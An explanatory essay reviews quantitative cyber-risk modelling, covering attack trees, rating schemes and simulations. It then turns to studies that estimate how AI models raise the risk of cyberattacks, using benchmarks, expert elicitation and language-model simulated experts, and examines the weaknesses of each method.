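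Their example has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a final loss of $1,000 at step 3. These are the expected losses for each route:

| Route | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 5 | 12.5% | $625 |
| 4 → 5 → 3 | 10 | 12.5% | $1,250 |
| 6 → 7 → 3 | 1 | 12.5% | $125 |
| 6 → 7 → 5 → 3 | 1 | 6.25% | $62.50 |

The total is $2,062.50. (The published example swaps the last two figures, which doesn't affect the total.) Step 5 is on two of the routes, which together account for $1,312.50, so halving its chance of success would save about $656 a year. Halving the chance at step 1 would save only $313. The simulation also gives a 90% interval for the yearly loss, from about $600 to $5,000, which the company can compare with the losses it is willing to accept.

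Adding up the routes can count the same loss twice. The last two routes start with the same attack, and if that attack can cause the $1,000 loss only once, the total is slightly too high. Krisper and colleagues also acknowledge that estimates for rare, catastrophic attacks could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that the calculation becomes much slower as the tree grows. Their example shows how to do the calculation, but because its inputs are invented, it can't test whether the resulting curve would match a company's real losses.

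### Attack trees with ratings

Cybersecurity analysts still use point ratings, even alongside mathematical proof. In *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification*, Lanzinger, Reiche and colleagues (2026) derive an attack tree from a model of a system and an analysis of its source code. Given the model, they prove that the tree contains every attack that could succeed. They then rate the likelihood of each step from 0 to 9 by averaging eight answers to a standard questionnaire.

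If an attacker needs two steps, they multiply the ratings and divide by 9. If either of two steps is enough, they take the higher rating. They apply this to a system that runs the same program on two computers from different manufacturers and releases the result only if both agree. The likelihood of tampering is 5.875 for one computer and 3.625 for the other, so the likelihood of tampering with both is

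5.875 × 3.625 / 9 = 2.37.

This lowers the likelihood of a manipulated result from "medium" to "low" and the overall risk from "high" to "medium".

Dividing by 9 treats the ratings as probabilities, so 5.875 becomes 65% and 3.625 becomes 40%, but the questionnaire doesn't measure probability. For the second computer, Lanzinger and colleagues rated "opportunity" 0 because they judged that the attacker had none. The other seven answers still raised the average to 3.625, which gave a 40% chance of attack. The answers they list for the first computer average 5.5 rather than 5.875, though this doesn't change the risk level.

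Taking the higher of two ratings causes a further error. If an attacker has two independent ways in, each with a 65% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 88%. The method gives 65% no matter how many ways in there are.

None of this affects the paper's main contribution, the proof about the tree. Lanzinger and colleagues say other methods of analysis can replace their ratings, so a company that has probabilities for the steps could use the same tree.

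### Ranking the risks of a construction project

In 2024, project-management researchers compared a risk matrix with simulation for the expansion of an industrial plant in South America. The project had 32 activities, a planned duration of 300 days and a planned cost of 30 million monetary units. The team first simulated the project 20,000 times with no risk events, varying only how long each activity took. They then added one risk at a time and measured how much it changed the 95th percentile of duration and cost.

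The simulation ranked the risks differently from the matrix. An interruption in supplies was the most serious threat to the schedule, although its likelihood rating was only "low". Another risk, which the team had recorded only as a threat to the schedule, ranked fourth for cost because delays cost money. A matrix also can't show whether a delay will change the finish date. For example, a five-day delay to an activity with ten days to spare doesn't make the project late.

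The researchers didn't compare either ranking with what went wrong on the project, so the difference between the two doesn't prove that the simulation's ranking was better. The inputs were also fairly crude, because they converted each rating into a range, such as 3% to 10% for a low likelihood, and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

Ranking risks by the 95th percentile can also hide a rare but severe delay. Without any risk events, the 95th percentile of the project's duration was 323 days. Suppose the duration is roughly normal around 300 days, and a new risk has a 2% chance of delaying the project by 200 days. That risk would move the 95th percentile by only about three days, because the delay happens in fewer than 5% of the simulations. A manager worried about such a delay would have to look at higher percentiles.

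### Testing a cyber model against real losses

A single company can't check its curve for rare losses against its own history. If a model gives a 2% yearly chance of losing more than $1m and the true chance is 4%, the company should expect two such losses in 50 years instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An insurer could test the 2% estimate much better. If it insured 1,000 companies that each had this chance, it would expect 20 such losses in a year, and usually between 12 and 29 if they were independent. If the true chance were 4%, it would see about 40, so one year of claims could show that the model was wrong. The test is weaker if the losses share a cause. A flaw in widely used software could hit 60 companies at once, and one such year wouldn't prove that 2% was too low as a long-run average.

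Incident records have further gaps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that victims often keep attacks secret to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they detect. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, so the share of attacks that succeed is hard to estimate. Sources often give very different values for the same statistic, and data more than a year old may be out of date.

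### Capability thresholds and AI rules

Most assessments of AI risk measure what a system can do. Developers test systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and decide in advance which safeguards to apply once a system reaches a set level of ability. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI, object that these thresholds apply to capabilities and not to risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk. They contrast this with American aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

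Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model. Whether a system that solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles helps criminals depends on what they can already do, whom they attack and how the victims defend themselves. A developer could reply that it can measure the puzzle score today, while estimating the damage would take a lot of guesswork. This is a good reason to use thresholds as a precaution, but it doesn't show where to set them.

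The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than capability testing. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on companies that sign it to model systemic risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The code calls for estimates of both probability and severity, but it allows scores and matrices as well as probability distributions, so a company can follow it without giving any numbers in real units.

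### From hacking puzzles to probabilities

In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues published *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an early attempt to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. They considered a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The team asked cybersecurity experts how that chance would change if the group had an AI that could solve certain puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark.

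The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and 40% to 65% with one that could solve the benchmark's hardest puzzles. Only five experts answered every question and understood it as the team intended. They had worked in two separate groups, which reached very different conclusions. These are the average estimates after discussion, with the difficulty of each puzzle measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it:

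| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that puzzles leave out. The five estimates for the 244-minute puzzle averaged 48%, but no expert gave a figure between 33% and 55%. Reporting only the average would hide what the experts disagreed about.

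The discussions may have widened the gap between the groups' estimates. For the 244-minute puzzle, one expert in group A first answered 40%, then moved to 55% after hearing from colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. In group B, the same expert might have lowered the estimate instead.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't settle the matter, and they recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. A trial of the malware step could distinguish between the two groups' views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 58%, it would need about 34 teams with AI and 34 without. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 33%, it would need about 500 of each.

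### A full model of AI-enabled attacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a methodology for estimating the whole risk instead of one step. It has six stages:

1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, and the team selected a small number that were plausible, common or likely to change because of AI.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success depends on further steps, such as getting into a network and spreading through it.
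3. Estimate each factor for attackers who don't use AI, based on past incidents and reviewed by an expert.
4. Choose benchmarks with tasks similar to those steps, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer with the three-point estimates described earlier.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the factors by simulation.

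Small changes in the factors can multiply into a large one. Here is a hypothetical example that uses only averages:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 41% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 | 22% |
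| Expected damage per year | $4m | $10.8m | 2.7 | |

Each share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 2.7. The team uses the same calculation to see which factors account for the change in each scenario.

Each run of the simulation draws all the factors from the same expert. This preserves some dependence between the factors, because an expert who expects AI to have a large effect on everything produces a high total. But the model leaves out other links. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this. They also leave out the usual allowance for routes to success that nobody has listed, which Kaplan and Garrick covered with their "other" category.

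The output is a distribution for average annual damage, not a loss exceedance curve. Suppose an attack causes $1 billion of damage once a century on average, and every expert knows this. The simulation would give $10m a year with no uncertainty, and the $1 billion would not appear in the output. According to its abstract, the methodology allows claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but this simulation can support only claims about the average. Estimating the chance of a catastrophic year would require the nested simulation described earlier, which the team left for later work.

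### Nine scenarios and two kinds of expert

The team applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates, then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

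Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. The human distribution also had a much heavier tail.

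This makes the other eight results hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the numbers can help people compare risks. But the comparisons may also be biased. If the simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities, a scenario in which AI mainly attracts more attackers will look less serious than one in which it mainly helps attacks succeed.

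In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the risk, part of the apparent reduction came from the simulated experts neglecting the tail of the distribution. They thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than for attacks without AI. This change in shape can distort the result. With a PERT distribution, a loss of at least $1m, most likely $2m and at most $20m has a mean of $4.8m. Lowering the maximum to $5m cuts the mean to $2.3m, even though the most likely loss is still $2m.

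### Can anyone check the AI estimates?

The main objection to these models is that there are few past events to test them against, and AI changes too fast for new ones to accumulate. By the time a year of attack data is available, criminals have better AI and companies have better defences, so nobody can tell which caused a change in losses. The estimates for "current" AI in the nine scenarios refer to systems that newer ones have since replaced.

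As a check, the team secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. They also compared the language model's estimates based on two different benchmarks and found them within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These checks can catch careless errors and inconsistency, but a reviewer and a model can both be wrong about something nobody has observed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be mistaken.

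The team replies that others can at least detect when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to refute. Experts can also use numbers to find the exact factor they disagree about. The team plans to publish predictions before uplift studies are run, and suggests that large technology companies, which see huge numbers of attacks, could look for the changes the models predict.

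One such prediction is that once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark, ransomware groups will carry out many more "double extortion" attacks, in which they both lock a victim's files and steal copies. The team expects the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. But the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals files without locking them. If other groups did the same, the number of double extortion attacks could fall even if AI made every attacker more effective.

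An uplift study avoids this problem because both groups of participants face the same task at the same time, but it can test only one part of the model. An experiment might show that AI raises the chance of writing working malware from 25% to 40%, but not how many more criminals would try or how much damage they would do. The human experts disagreed most about those two quantities. Researchers also can't recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic trial of espionage.
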